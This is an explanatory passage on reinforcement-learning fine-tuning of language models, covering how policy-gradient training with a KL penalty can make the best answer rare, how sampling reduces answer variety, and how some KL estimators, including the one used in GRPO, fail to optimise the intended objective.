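Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that ordinary policy-gradient training, which raises the probability of answers in proportion to their reward, can make the best answer exponentially rare before its probability recovers. In the problem they construct, the starting model needs at most six tries on average to produce a best answer. The average reward rises throughout training because probability moves to answers that are good but not the best. This happens even without sampling error and with any strength of KL penalty. A penalty weak enough to allow a nearly optimal result pulls the model back only after the best answer has almost disappeared.

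They propose resetting the reference. Each round can then have a strong penalty and a modest goal, so the best answer never becomes rare, and the rounds together still reach the optimum. They prove this for a simplified model of learning in which only the last layer of the network changes. The rounds can still reach the optimum because many mild tilts are equivalent to one strong tilt.

Random sampling also reduces variety. Suppose a model gives each of two equally good answers half the time, and each training step samples one and raises its probability by 0.1. Averaged over which answer is sampled, each answer's probability stays at one half, but the entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 in either case. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) show that under certain conditions such losses accumulate over many steps, even though a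 single step can raise entropy. They find the same downward trend when training penalises every answer equally. They therefore propose a KL penalty that applies only to the proportions among correct answers, so the model can still become more accurate.

Finally, some popular programs do not optimise the objective their users write down. There are too many possible answers to calculate the KL divergence exactly, so the programs estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examined how they use the estimates. One simple estimate is log(p(y)/q(y)) for a sampled answer. Subtracting it from the reward moves the model in the right direction on average. But if a program differentiates the estimate directly, the average gradient is zero, because probabilities always sum to 1, and the penalty contributes only noise.

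GRPO, the algorithm used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, takes the gradient of a different estimate of the divergence. This gradient is stable, but it acts like a penalty on the reversed divergence at each token, so its optimum is not the tilted distribution. Shah and colleagues compared this method with the correct one on mathematics and science questions, using a penalty rate of 0.05. The correct method scored higher, with relative gains of 6 per cent on mathematics and 19 per cent on science for Qwen2.5-7B, and 16 and 4 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a correction to the estimate GRPO uses.

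Raising the penalty rate lowered scores in these experiments, which fits the trend towards weak penalties. But a penalty helped when the model writing the answers lagged several updates behind the model being trained, which is common in large training runs because it saves time. Training was then unstable without a penalty, and a rate of only 0.005 stabilized it. At that rate the ideal tilted distribution is almost the same as with no penalty, so the benefit must come from the penalty's effect on the path training takes.
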